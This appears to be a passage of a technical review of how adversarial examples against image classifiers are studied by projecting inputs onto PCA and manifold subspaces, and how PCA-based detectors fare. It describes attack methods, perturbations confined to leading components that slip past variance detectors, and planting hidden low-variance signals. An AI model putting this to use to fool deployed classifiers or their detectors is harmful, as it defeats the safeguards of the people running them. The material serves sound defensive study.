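# Projecting inputs into low-dimensional subspaces to study adversarial examples

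## Images as vectors, and what projecting onto a subspace does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, a change too faint to see causes an image-recognition network to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence (reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Researchers first reported this weakness in deep networks in 2013, and its cause is still in dispute.

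Some researchers look for a geometric cause of adversarial examples. They treat an image as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the adversarial change as a short arrow starting at that point. They then project the arrow onto a small subspace to measure how much of it lies in particular directions, such as those in which real images vary or those in which the classifier's label changes soonest. The resulting numbers are easy to misread because, in high dimensions, almost any arrow lies almost entirely outside a given small subspace.

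### Vectors, boundaries and budgets

A digital image is a list of brightness values. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528. Writing these values in a column gives a vector x with d coordinates, where d is the ambient dimension. The lengths of these vectors and the angles between them don't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change them.

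A classifier gives an input x one score for each class and labels x with the highest-scoring class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the inputs where their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). This is one equation in d unknowns, so its solutions form a surface of dimension d − 1, usually curved, that divides the input space as a sheet divides a room.

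An adversarial perturbation δ is a small vector that carries x across the boundary, so that x + δ gets the wrong label. Its size must be limited, because a large enough δ can turn the image into a real example of another class. This limit is the budget, ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, lets all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.03 at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. In general, an ℓ∞ budget ε allows ℓ2 lengths up to √d·ε. On MNIST, √d is 28, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, warn for that reason against comparing results across the two norms directly.

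The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) changes with each coordinate of the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back within the budget if it has left, and repeats. In adversarial training, the developer runs this search at every update to look for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Researchers measure new defences against adversarial training. A search of K steps makes training take roughly K times as much computation.

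### Orthogonal projection

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few fixed vectors: a line or plane through the origin, or the same thing in more dimensions. To project δ onto a subspace of dimension m, choose m mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it and make them the columns of a d × m matrix U, so that UᵀU = I. The product Uᵀδ is a list of m numbers, the distances that δ runs along each basis vector. Multiplying by U turns the list back into a vector with d coordinates. The two steps together are the projection matrix

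P = UUᵀ.

The vector Pδ is the point of the subspace nearest to δ. What is left over, (I − P)δ, is the residual, and it is perpendicular to the subspace. So every perturbation splits in two, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths add up:

δ = Pδ + (I − P)δ

‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

The squared lengths of a perturbation's orthogonal projection and its residual add up to the squared length of the perturbation, so researchers can measure the share inside a subspace as ‖Pδ‖²/‖δ‖². For example, projecting δ = (3, 4, 12) onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (3, 4, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 12). Their squared lengths are 25 and 144, which add up to 169. The projection has 15% of δ's squared length (25/169) and 38% of its length (5/13). Researchers report sometimes one percentage and sometimes the other.

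UUᵀ is a projection only if the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, so anyone starting from an arbitrary set of directions has to orthonormalise them first. Johnson and Rim do this with the QR factorisation, a standard routine. An orthogonal projection never increases a vector's ℓ2 norm, but it can increase its largest coordinate. For example, projecting (1, 1) onto the line through (2, 1) gives (1.2, 0.6). A perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit may therefore exceed that limit after projection.

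### Principal components and the data manifold

The directions in U have to come from somewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes them from the data. Subtract the mean image μ from each of N images, form the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ,

and compute its eigenvectors. The first principal component is the direction along which the images vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to all earlier components, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. For photographs the leading components are broad, smooth patterns and the trailing ones look like pixel noise. (Some authors also rescale the data to equal variance along every component, which they call whitening.)

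PCA fits one flat subspace to the whole dataset, but the set of real images is not flat. AI Village's *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples* illustrates this with a handwritten 8, which remains an 8 if you shift it, rotate it a little, scale it, or stretch only its upper loop. There may be 7 to 10 such independent changes, and together they trace out a small disk of that many dimensions around the image, within a 784-dimensional space. The disks around neighbouring 8s join into a curved surface called the data manifold. *3L-D* (2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the idea that natural images concentrate near such a surface, whose dimension reflects the number of independent factors of variation. The number of these factors is called the intrinsic dimension.

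The tangent space at an image on the manifold is the flat subspace that touches the manifold there. Its directions are the small changes that lead to other plausible images. The directions perpendicular to it make up the normal space, whose dimension, called the codimension, is d minus the manifold's intrinsic dimension. The on-manifold part of a perturbation is its projection onto the tangent space, and the off-manifold part is the residual.

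Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs, so researchers approximate its tangent space at a given image from samples. They can run PCA on only the few hundred images nearest to it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses the span of the image's 50 nearest neighbours. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They change each number in the code slightly, one at a time, and use the resulting changes in the rebuilt image as tangent directions.

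The choice of how many directions to keep is a weak point of this approach. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) quotes earlier estimates of 7–13 for MNIST, 13–26 for CIFAR-10 and 26–43 for ImageNet. Its own estimates for CIFAR-10 birds range from 16 to 34, depending on the variant of the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight estimators on the same set of handwritten 1s and got values from 8 to 85. Seven of the eight stayed below 16, but their estimates still differed by about a factor of two. All the CIFAR-10 estimates put the codimension above 3,000, but the tangent dimension, m in the projection, is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Shamir and colleagues used 128 and conceded that it may be too many.

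### How much of a random vector a subspace holds

Suppose someone measures an adversarial perturbation and finds that 98% of its squared length lies off the manifold. Whether this is interesting depends on how much of a non-adversarial vector's squared length would lie off the manifold.

Draw a vector r whose d coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. Such a vector has no preferred direction, so we may rotate the axes until the subspace is the span of the first m of them. The share inside is then

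(r₁² + … + r_m²) / (r₁² + … + r_d²).

The d fractions rᵢ²/‖r‖² add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/d, and the sum of any m of them has mean m/d. The result is the same if the vector is fixed and the subspace is random, which is the case *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) covers.

For a CIFAR-10 image and a 50-dimensional subspace, m/d = 50/3,072, so on average 1.6% of a random vector's squared length lies inside the subspace and 98.4% outside. The share inside follows a Beta distribution with parameters m/2 and (d − m)/2, as *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves for a random vector and *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) proves for a random subspace. Its standard deviation here is 0.3 percentage points, so individual draws stay close to the average. A perturbation that is "98% off the manifold"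 may therefore be no different from noise. A perturbation only 95% outside would be more than ten standard deviations from the average, and would be surprising because so much of it lies along the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues compared their measurements with this baseline. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part, a ratio expected to be √(d/m) for a random vector. For CIFAR-10 the measured ratio was 5.59, against 4.89 by chance, so the perturbations pointed slightly more away from the estimated manifold than random vectors would. The ratio was 3.68 against 7 for MNIST and 5.5 against 6.48 for ImageNet, so on those two datasets the perturbations ran along the manifold more than random vectors would. The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold on all three datasets, as almost any vector would be.

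Angles also need to be compared with those of random directions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses data that lie on circles, which have one tangent direction, and an attack that takes a single gradient step. In codimension 1, where the whole space is a plane, 88% of the perturbations fell within 10° of the normal direction, compared with 11% of random directions, so the perturbations do favor the normal direction. The higher figure in codimension 500, 93%, is not evidence of a preference, because nearly every random direction in 501 dimensions is within 10° of the normal space.

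The formula m/d applies only to squared length. To study the effect on the classifier, researchers need a control in which they repeat the measurement with a random subspace of the same dimension. Johnson and Rim ran such a control on MNIST. They used AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, and limited each perturbation's ℓ2 norm to a tenth of the image's. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of the test set. For each image, they then computed seven input directions from the pattern of active and inactive units in the network, removed the part of the perturbation lying in the span of those directions, and tested the image again. The success rate fell to 9.20%. With random seven-dimensional subspaces, it fell only to 25.42%, the median of five trials.

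Seven dimensions out of 784 hold 0.9% of a random vector's squared length, so it makes sense that random removal did little. The small effect it had probably came from perturbations that had only just crossed the boundary. However, the control matches the subspaces only in dimension. A random subspace of pixel space consists mostly of fine-grained noise, while the adversarial changes in this experiment look like smudged pencil, so random subspaces of smooth patterns would be a tougher comparison.

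### Four operations that share a name

Authors use "projection" for at least four procedures.

| Operation | What the researcher computes | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting the image | the label of μ + P(x − μ) | Does the label survive when only the subspace is left? |
| Projecting the perturbation | the share ‖Pδ‖²/‖δ‖², and the labels of x + Pδ and x + (I − P)δ | Where does a perturbation already found lie, and which part changes the label? |
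| Confining the attack | the shortest δ within the subspace that changes the label | Does an adversarial perturbation exist there, and how long must it be? |
| Viewing a slice | the labels of x + au + bv over a grid of values a and b | Where does the boundary run in the plane through x along u and v? |

Projecting an adversarial image removes part of the clean image along with part of the perturbation. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from lost detail, so the clean image has to be projected too as a check. Centring the subspace on the original image x instead of the dataset mean avoids this problem, because x + δ then projects to x + Pδ. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* does this with a subspace built from 50 neighbours of the test image. The projections of adversarial examples were almost always the original test images, and the paper concludes that the examples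 leave the manifold almost orthogonally. But the subspace has only 50 of the 784 dimensions, so random noise would also have about 97% of its length outside it.

Projecting a perturbation and confining an attack are the pair most often run together, and they can seem to contradict each other. Shamir and colleagues did both. When they took ordinary PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and kept only the on-manifold part, that part produced 4% of the change in the classifier's scores. It would be wrong to infer that no adversarial perturbation exists along the manifold. They also ran PGD with every gradient step projected onto the tangent space, and this attack succeeded, at about six times the usual distance. (*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) builds its attack in a similar way, and afterwards moves the point from the flat tangent space back to the curved manifold.)

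The two results are consistent if the classifier is nearly linear close to the image. An unconstrained attack then follows the gradient, and if 1/R of the gradient's length lies in the subspace, an attack confined there needs R times the distance. On MNIST, R was 3.68 and the confined attack needed 3.64 times the distance; on CIFAR-10, the numbers were 5.59 and 6.23. Much of the extra distance therefore follows from how little of the gradient lies in the subspace.

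To make a slice, the researcher picks two directions, evaluates the classifier on the plane they span through x, and colours the plane by label. A slice doesn't move any points, so distances in the picture are true distances in input space. Paiton and colleagues prefer slices for this reason, since flattening a high-dimensional cloud of points onto a plane distorts the distances between them and can put distinct points on the same spot. However, a slice shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, so a boundary that is far from x within the plane may be very near x in a direction outside it.

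### What "adversarial subspace" means

The phrase "adversarial subspace" has at least three meanings in the literature. Paiton and colleagues use it for a linear span. They find up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary is close to an image, and study the space those directions generate. AI Village uses "subspace" loosely for a region of input space that the classifier gets wrong, which need not be flat or pass through any particular point. Paiton and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper by Ma and colleagues on detecting attacks, which uses the phrase for the neighbourhood of an adversarial example and estimates the neighbourhood's dimension from the distances to nearby points.

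A claim that is true of one of these can be false of another. A linear span contains −δ whenever it contains δ, but a classifier that misclassifies x + δ may well classify x − δ correctly. The span also contains every direction between two adversarial ones, along which the decision boundary may be farther from x. The rest of this report uses the following terms.

- Adversarial direction: a direction from an image along which the decision boundary lies within the budget.
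- Adversarial subspace: the linear span of several adversarial directions. Some of its vectors may fool nothing.
- Adversarial region: a set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whatever its shape.
- Local dimension: an estimate of the number of dimensions in which data points spread out around a given input. It describes a cloud of points, and no linear space need go with it.

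## Adversarial images along the principal components of the data

The principal components of the training set give researchers the same directions to test for every image and classifier. Photographs hardly vary along the last components, and changes in those directions look like faint pixel noise, so a perturbation that has to stay invisible might well lie there. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that adversarial perturbations do lie there, and they used this to build a detector that separated some attacks from clean images perfectly. Later work traced part of the result to a peculiarity of one dataset, and how much of the rest holds depends on the attack.

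### Whitening and the variance detector

The method needs the training images but not the classifier.

1. Run PCA on the training images: centre them on their mean μ and decompose the covariance matrix as C = UΣUᵀ. The columns u₁, …, u_d of U are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds their variances λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d.
2. Whiten the image under test: z = Σ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ). Its i-th entry is zᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ)/√λᵢ, the image's coefficient on component i in units of that component's standard deviation.
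3. Throw away the early entries of z and compute the variance of the remaining ones. This gives one number per image.
4. Flag the image if the number is unusually large.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried two attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by the same amount according to the sign of the loss gradient. They set that amount to 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Their iterative attack takes repeated steps of size 1 on that scale and penalizes the perturbation's ℓ2 length. They aimed each image at a random target class and kept it only if the classifier gave that class more than 50% probability.

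The detector was evaluated by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Dataset | Entries of z used | AUROC, one-step attack | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs) | 10,000 to 12,288 | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 to 3,072 | 100.0% | 92.8% |
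| MNIST | 700 to 784 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On all three datasets, every one-step image had a variance more than ten standard deviations from the average for clean images. On MNIST, the distance was more than ten billion standard deviations.

Hendrycks and Gimpel then tried to produce adversarial images that would evade the detector. They repeated the iterative search but required the variance of the late entries to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They concluded that normal variances seem hard to achieve with these two attacks, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

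### How whitening magnifies a small change

A perturbation δ adds uᵢᵀδ/√λᵢ to the i-th whitened coefficient. A shift of 0.01 is ten standard deviations along a component with standard deviation 0.001, but only 0.002 standard deviations along a leading component with standard deviation 5. After whitening, a perturbation spread evenly over all components will therefore appear almost only in the coefficients of the lowest-variance components.

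Random noise is spread evenly in just this way: Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every pixel also has standard deviation s along every component. It raises the variance of the i-th whitened coefficient from 1 to

1 + s²/λᵢ.

With s = 0.01 and √λᵢ = 0.001, the noise raises the variance of the whitened coefficient from 1 to 101. Noise this weak is barely visible and would rarely change the label, yet a plot of the whitened coefficients would look like Hendrycks and Gimpel's plots of adversarial images, with ordinary early coefficients and huge late ones. Large late coefficients are therefore evidence of added fine-grained detail, which could come from an attacker or a grainy camera. Telling the two apart requires comparing adversarial images with noisy ones, but Hendrycks and Gimpel compared adversarial images only with clean ones.

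*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) compares adversarial perturbations with random noise on CIFAR-10. If a perturbation δ is independent of the image, it raises the variance along component i from λᵢ to at most λᵢ + ‖δ‖², and it reaches this bound only if δ lies entirely along uᵢ. Noise of the same length raises the variance to λᵢ + ‖δ‖²/d on average. Averaged over 1,000 images, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, one-step adversarial perturbations came much closer to the bound along the last component than Gaussian or uniform noise did. For this attack, then, magnified noise does not fully explain the result, because the perturbation itself leans towards the last component.

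Noise still makes detection harder. Cheng and colleagues built a detector that combines the last 32 components with a measure of how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image, and fitted it to clean images only. It distinguished adversarial images from clean ones with an average AUROC of 94.9% over eight attacks. When they added Gaussian noise to the clean images, the AUROC fell to 86.7% at a standard deviation of 8/255 and to 78.4% at 32/255. They ran this control only on the combined detector, so its ability to distinguish noisy images from adversarial ones may come largely from the curvature measure.

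People who whiten data for other purposes regard the magnification as a nuisance. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) whitens the features of image and text encoders before comparing them, and adds 10⁻⁴ to each eigenvalue because the low-variance directions may hold mostly noise. In the example above, adding that constant would reduce ten standard deviations to one. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) uses a partial whitening with a similar effect. It gives directions with variance far above a chosen constant a variance of 1, and shrinks directions with variance far below the constant towards zero. Either method would remove most of what the variance detector measures if the late eigenvalues are well below the constant.

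### The border pixels of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detection methods, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used their own attack, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of taking steps of a fixed size. For each principal component, they computed the average absolute coefficient separately for the clean training digits and for adversarial versions of the test digits. On MNIST, they found the same pattern as Hendrycks and Gimpel, with no difference on the first components and a large difference on the last.

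They then traced the difference to pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always exactly zero because the makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger frame. PCA assigns these pixels to the last components, and the last 74 of the 784 carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the training variance in total. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used 85 coefficients on MNIST, and 74 of them came from this group.

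Small changes to border pixels could produce figures like ten billion standard deviations. A pixel with values between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the total variance of an MNIST image is at most 196, and the standard deviation along any of those 74 components is at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Changing a border pixel from 0 to 0.04 shifts the image along at least one of them by hundreds of billions of standard deviations. Most attacks change the border slightly because nothing prevents it. A clean digit written close to the edge of the frame would also trigger the detector.

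Carlini and Wagner concluded that the effect is an artefact of MNIST rather than an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. When they made the same comparison on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

They also found adversarial examples that change only the first principal components, and the detector missed them. If uᵢᵀδ = 0 for every late component, x + δ has the same late coefficients as x, and therefore the same variance, so the detector cannot distinguish the two images. Adversarial images with normal variances therefore exist, and the earlier search on MNIST failed to produce any because of how it searched. The same reasoning applies to every detector that uses only the last components, however it processes them.

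Restricting an adversarial perturbation to the first principal components can make it easier to see. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, searched for the point on the decision boundary nearest to each image, once without restriction and once within the span of the highest-variance components of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the unrestricted points looked identical to the original images, while the restricted ones had key parts of the object blacked out or had different colours. An attacker with more components available would presumably need less drastic changes.

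### Two answers for CIFAR-10

Hendrycks and Gimpel separated adversarial from clean CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of at least 92.8%, whereas Carlini and Wagner found no difference between the two. Border pixels can't explain this conflict, but perturbation size may. All lengths below are for pixel values in a range of width 1.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 length of perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|
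| Hendrycks and Gimpel, one-step | about 2.2 (every pixel moves by 10/255) | AUROC 100% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, iterative | 0.43 on average | AUROC 92.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, nearest example | 0.169 on average | no detectable difference |

(The 0.43 comes from a separate experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel with the same step size and length penalty.)

The variance that a perturbation adds to the whitened coefficients grows with the square of its length. If all three perturbations were spread over the components in the same proportions, the nearest-example attack would add about a sixth of the variance that the iterative attack adds, and less than a hundredth of what the one-step attack adds. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for clean and adversarial images, an AUROC of 92.8% means that the two averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. By a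 rough calculation, dividing that gap by 6.5 would lower the AUROC to about 59%, not far above guessing.

Perturbation size is probably not the only reason the results differ. Carlini and Wagner compared averages component by component, whereas the original detector pools 573 whitened coefficients within each image. A small excess is easy to overlook in a plot of averages. The two teams also attacked different networks. But the choice of attack alone can produce most of the disagreement, and the attack with the shortest perturbations is the more demanding test.

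Cheng and colleagues retested the last components on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, and their results fit this explanation. The last 32 components alone gave an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 50.0% for the first 32 with the same kind of anomaly detector. But most of the attacks made far larger changes than those in Carlini and Wagner's nearest examples. Three could change every pixel by up to 8/255, two had an ℓ2 budget of 1, and one, AutoAttack, could change every pixel by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. The combined detector scored 99.9% or more on the three attacks with the 8/255 budget, 94.3% on Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 84.6% on DeepFool, an attack that tries to keep the ℓ2 length small. Cheng and colleagues report the 88.5% only as an average over all eight attacks, so it doesn't show how detectable the shortest perturbations are from the last components alone.

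The 50.0% for the first components also needs a qualification. With a second type of anomaly detector, the first 32 components gave 10.9% on SparseFool, an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, and 29.3% on AutoAttack. Scores that far below 50% mean that the detector consistently rated the adversarial images as more normal than the clean ones, so the heaviest attacks did change the leading components. All eight attacks were standard attacks on the classifier, and none was adaptive, meaning designed to evade the detector as well.

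### Where perturbations lie before whitening

A whitened coefficient depends on both how far the perturbation moves the image along a component and how little clean images vary along it. Mouton isolates the first factor by measuring the perturbation in pixel units. For each image, the method takes the nearest point on the decision boundary, as found by a version of DeepFool, and computes the absolute size of the change along each principal component. It scales each image's values so that the largest is 1, sums them for each component over 10,000 images, and reports each component's share of the total. A random vector would give every component the same share, 1/3,072.

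Mouton applied this to twelve networks and found that the shares were far from equal. Three networks were trained for each of four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with augmented training images, the house-number dataset SVHN, and CINIC-10, another set of small photographs.

- The top components, which hold 70% of the variance in the data, received less than about 1% of the perturbation.
- The middle components, with the next 29% of the variance, had the largest shares individually. A few of them stood out sharply from their neighbours.
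- The lowest components, with the last 1% of the variance, received 40% to 80% between them, but each one's share was small.

The lowest group has a large total mostly because it contains so many components. If it contained 2,400 of the 3,072 components, for example, a random vector would have about 78% of its total there. Compared with random vectors, these perturbations have smaller coefficients on the top components and larger ones on the middle components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that adversarial images put "abnormal emphasis" on low-ranked components therefore applies to coefficients divided by very small standard deviations. In raw pixels, the shortest perturbations are strongest, per component, in the middle of the ranking.

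This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found more of the perturbation on the last component than would be expected from noise, but the attacks were different. DeepFool follows the gradient, while the one-step attack replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, so a pixel with almost no influence on the label changes as much as the most influential one. That could well add fine-grained content that the gradient lacks. If so, part of what detectors find in the last components comes from the sign operation and is weak evidence of where classifiers are vulnerable.

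*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) shows that a classifier can deliberately be made vulnerable along the last principal components of its training data. The experiments projected CIFAR-100 images onto these components and planted the resulting faint patterns as hidden signals in five separate models. The models became vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations on all test images, though the method was not meant to affect their ordinary test performance. The paper concludes that low-variance components in the data are a sufficient condition for adversarial vulnerability. Mouton's measurements suggest, however, that ordinary training, without planted signals, produces weaknesses centred on the middle components.

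A low-ranked component can still be relevant to the task, because PCA ignores the labels. Mouton gives an example in which one coordinate is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and all the others are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The useful coordinate has a variance of 1 and the others have 100 each, so PCA ranks the useful one last. Mouton doubts that natural images are like this, since distances to the boundary measured along the leading components predicted test accuracy better than ordinary distances did. Still, a perturbation along a late component may change something that the classifier has good reason to use.

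A result from adversarial training also counts against a simple division into safe leading components and dangerous trailing ones. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) studies a type of network whose hidden units correspond to hyperplanes in pixel space, and measures how well the hyperplanes' weights align with the top principal components of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Alignment was higher in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones. If standard networks were fragile because they neglected the leading components, adversarial training should have increased the alignment. Both datasets are simple, and one has the border pixels described above, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

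### Principal components of a single image

PCA over a dataset requires more memory and computation as images grow. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 23 billion entries, which take some 90 gigabytes to store. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by running PCA on one image at a time, which requires no training set. It treats a 224 × 224 colour image as 224 data points, one per row, each with 672 numbers (224 pixels times three colours). PCA on these rows gives 224 components, which describe how the rows of that image resemble one another.

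The detector first classifies the full image. It then rebuilds the image without its last component and classifies it again, then without its last two, and so on until the label changes. It records the number of components k at that point and the probability p that the classifier gives the label there. Jere and colleagues call this pair the (k, p) point. They found that clean and adversarial images fell into different regions of the plane, so they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart.

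Jere and colleagues tested three networks against three attacks (DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes one pixel at a time), using 100 adversarial images for each of the nine combinations and 128 clean ones. The detector's accuracy averaged 94.81% when it was trained and tested on the same combination. It was 93.36% when the detector was trained on one combination and applied to the others, so whatever it detects is common to several networks and attacks. They note that the method needs many rows and doesn't suit small images. They did not test it against an adaptive attack.

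It is less clear that the (k, p) point reflects anything specific to principal components. All three attacks are designed to keep the change small, so their images tend to lie just past the decision boundary, and removing a little detail may be enough to move them back across it. The network had classified all the clean images in the test correctly, and such images usually lie farther from the boundary. Blurring the image by degrees might separate the two groups just as well. A good control would be clean images that the network classifies with low confidence, which also lie near a boundary. Jere and colleagues' method also differs from dataset PCA in that it computes the components from the image under test, so the perturbation changes the components themselves, and a clean image and its adversarial version are projected onto slightly different subspaces.

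In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) detect adversarial images by their closeness to the decision boundary. They compute the principal components of CIFAR-10, add random noise to an image's coefficients on the last 1,000, and flag the image if its label changes in any of up to 25 tries. The idea is that noise on these components hardly alters the picture, so an image whose label changes must already have been close to the boundary. The method caught every image made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 95% of those from another attack that minimises distance, but only 75% of the one-step and PGD images. It also flagged 1.9% of clean images.

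The variance detector does the reverse. Short perturbations add too little variance to detect but leave the image right beside the boundary, whereas large ones add a lot of variance and can move the image well beyond it. Both detectors use the last principal components, but they measure quite different things. Yadav and colleagues did not repeat the test with noise in 1,000 random directions, so it is unknown how much the low-variance components contributed to their result.

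### What is left of the claim

The 2016 claim no longer holds for adversarial images in general. Perturbations can leave the last components untouched, and the shortest perturbations put their largest individual shares on the middle components. A narrower claim still holds for CIFAR-10 images, where common attacks with a limit such as 8/255 per pixel add measurable variance to the last components if the attacker isn't trying to evade a detector. Even this claim needs a comparison with noise of the same size.

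Recent papers mostly use PCA for other purposes. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites both Hendrycks and Gimpel and Jere and colleagues, but it aims to make the classifier itself more robust. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) detects attacks using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its method had the best average result on every classifier tested except one, where it came second. The method uses PCA to combine values into a detection score, which, averaged over attacks, separated clean from adversarial images better than taking the minimum, maximum or mean.

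## Subspaces and local dimension in a network's hidden layers

The detectors described so far mostly look for signs of an attack in the pixels. From 2016 on, researchers also applied PCA and related tools to the values a network computes in its hidden layers.

Each layer l of a network takes the output of the layer before it and computes a new list of numbers, its activations, as z_l = f_l(z_{l−1}), starting from the image, z₀ = x. The last hidden layer of a typical CIFAR-10 network has 512 activations. Because these activations form a vector, a researcher can run PCA on the activations of many images, project them onto a subspace, or measure distances between them.

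Carlini and Wagner, discussing a detector of this kind, give one reason to test hidden layers instead of pixels. Later layers capture what an image depicts, so a simple test may work better there. A second reason is that the pixel budget doesn't directly limit how far the activations move, and by the last layer they have to move far enough to change the label. The activations of an adversarial image must therefore differ from those of the original, but they may still resemble those of clean images of the wrong class. Much of the disagreement over these detectors is about how often that happens.

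### Principal components of activations

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) ran PCA on the activations of 50,000 clean images and 4,000 adversarial ones in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They whitened the coefficients with the clean images' standard deviations.

The adversarial images lay in the middle of the clean ones on the first two components. They spread more widely than clean images on the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some were 5 or 10 standard deviations out. This resembles the result for pixels. But the adversarial images varied less than clean ones on the first 500 to 700 components, so the attack had weakened the signals that carry most of the information. The class scores were weaker too. Clean images had on average one class with a raw score above 20, while adversarial images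 had 0.01. The network could still assign over 90% confidence to the wrong class because its final step, softmax, compares the scores with one another, and the other classes' scores had fallen even more.

A classifier trained on the last components separated adversarial from clean images with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li gave it up. As with pixels, an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid changing the last components, which hardly affect the label.

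The detector Li and Li proposed instead uses the earlier, convolutional layers. Each of these layers outputs a grid of positions, with one number per filter at each position. Li and Li treat the positions as samples from a distribution and summarise them by the average size of each PCA coefficient and by each filter's minimum, maximum and quartiles. A linear classifier is applied to the first layer's summary. If it classifies the image as clearly normal, the image leaves the cascade. Otherwise a second classifier uses the summaries of the first two layers, and so on. The cascade flags an image only if no stage classifies it as clearly normal. It was 90.7% accurate on VGG-16 and 83.4% on AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers.

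Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained and tested it on their own attack. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%. Flagging 40% of images at random would catch 40% of the adversarial ones, so the first stage did only 16 percentage points better than chance on CIFAR-10.

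Carlini and Wagner also report that the whole cascade flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These figures may not apply to the original design, because the cascade they describe rejects an image as soon as any stage does, so false alarms accumulate. In Li and Li's version, one stage is enough to clear an image, so each further stage reduces false alarms. The first-stage figures don't depend on this difference, and they are still poor. Li and Li set their thresholds so that each stage would let through no more than 2% or 3% of adversarial images, but the first stage let through 38% on MNIST.

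### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured dimension instead of direction. Their measure, LID, depends on how fast neighbours accumulate as one moves outwards from a point. If points fill an m-dimensional space evenly, the number within distance r grows as r^m. So if there are 10 points within distance 1 and 80 within distance 2, then

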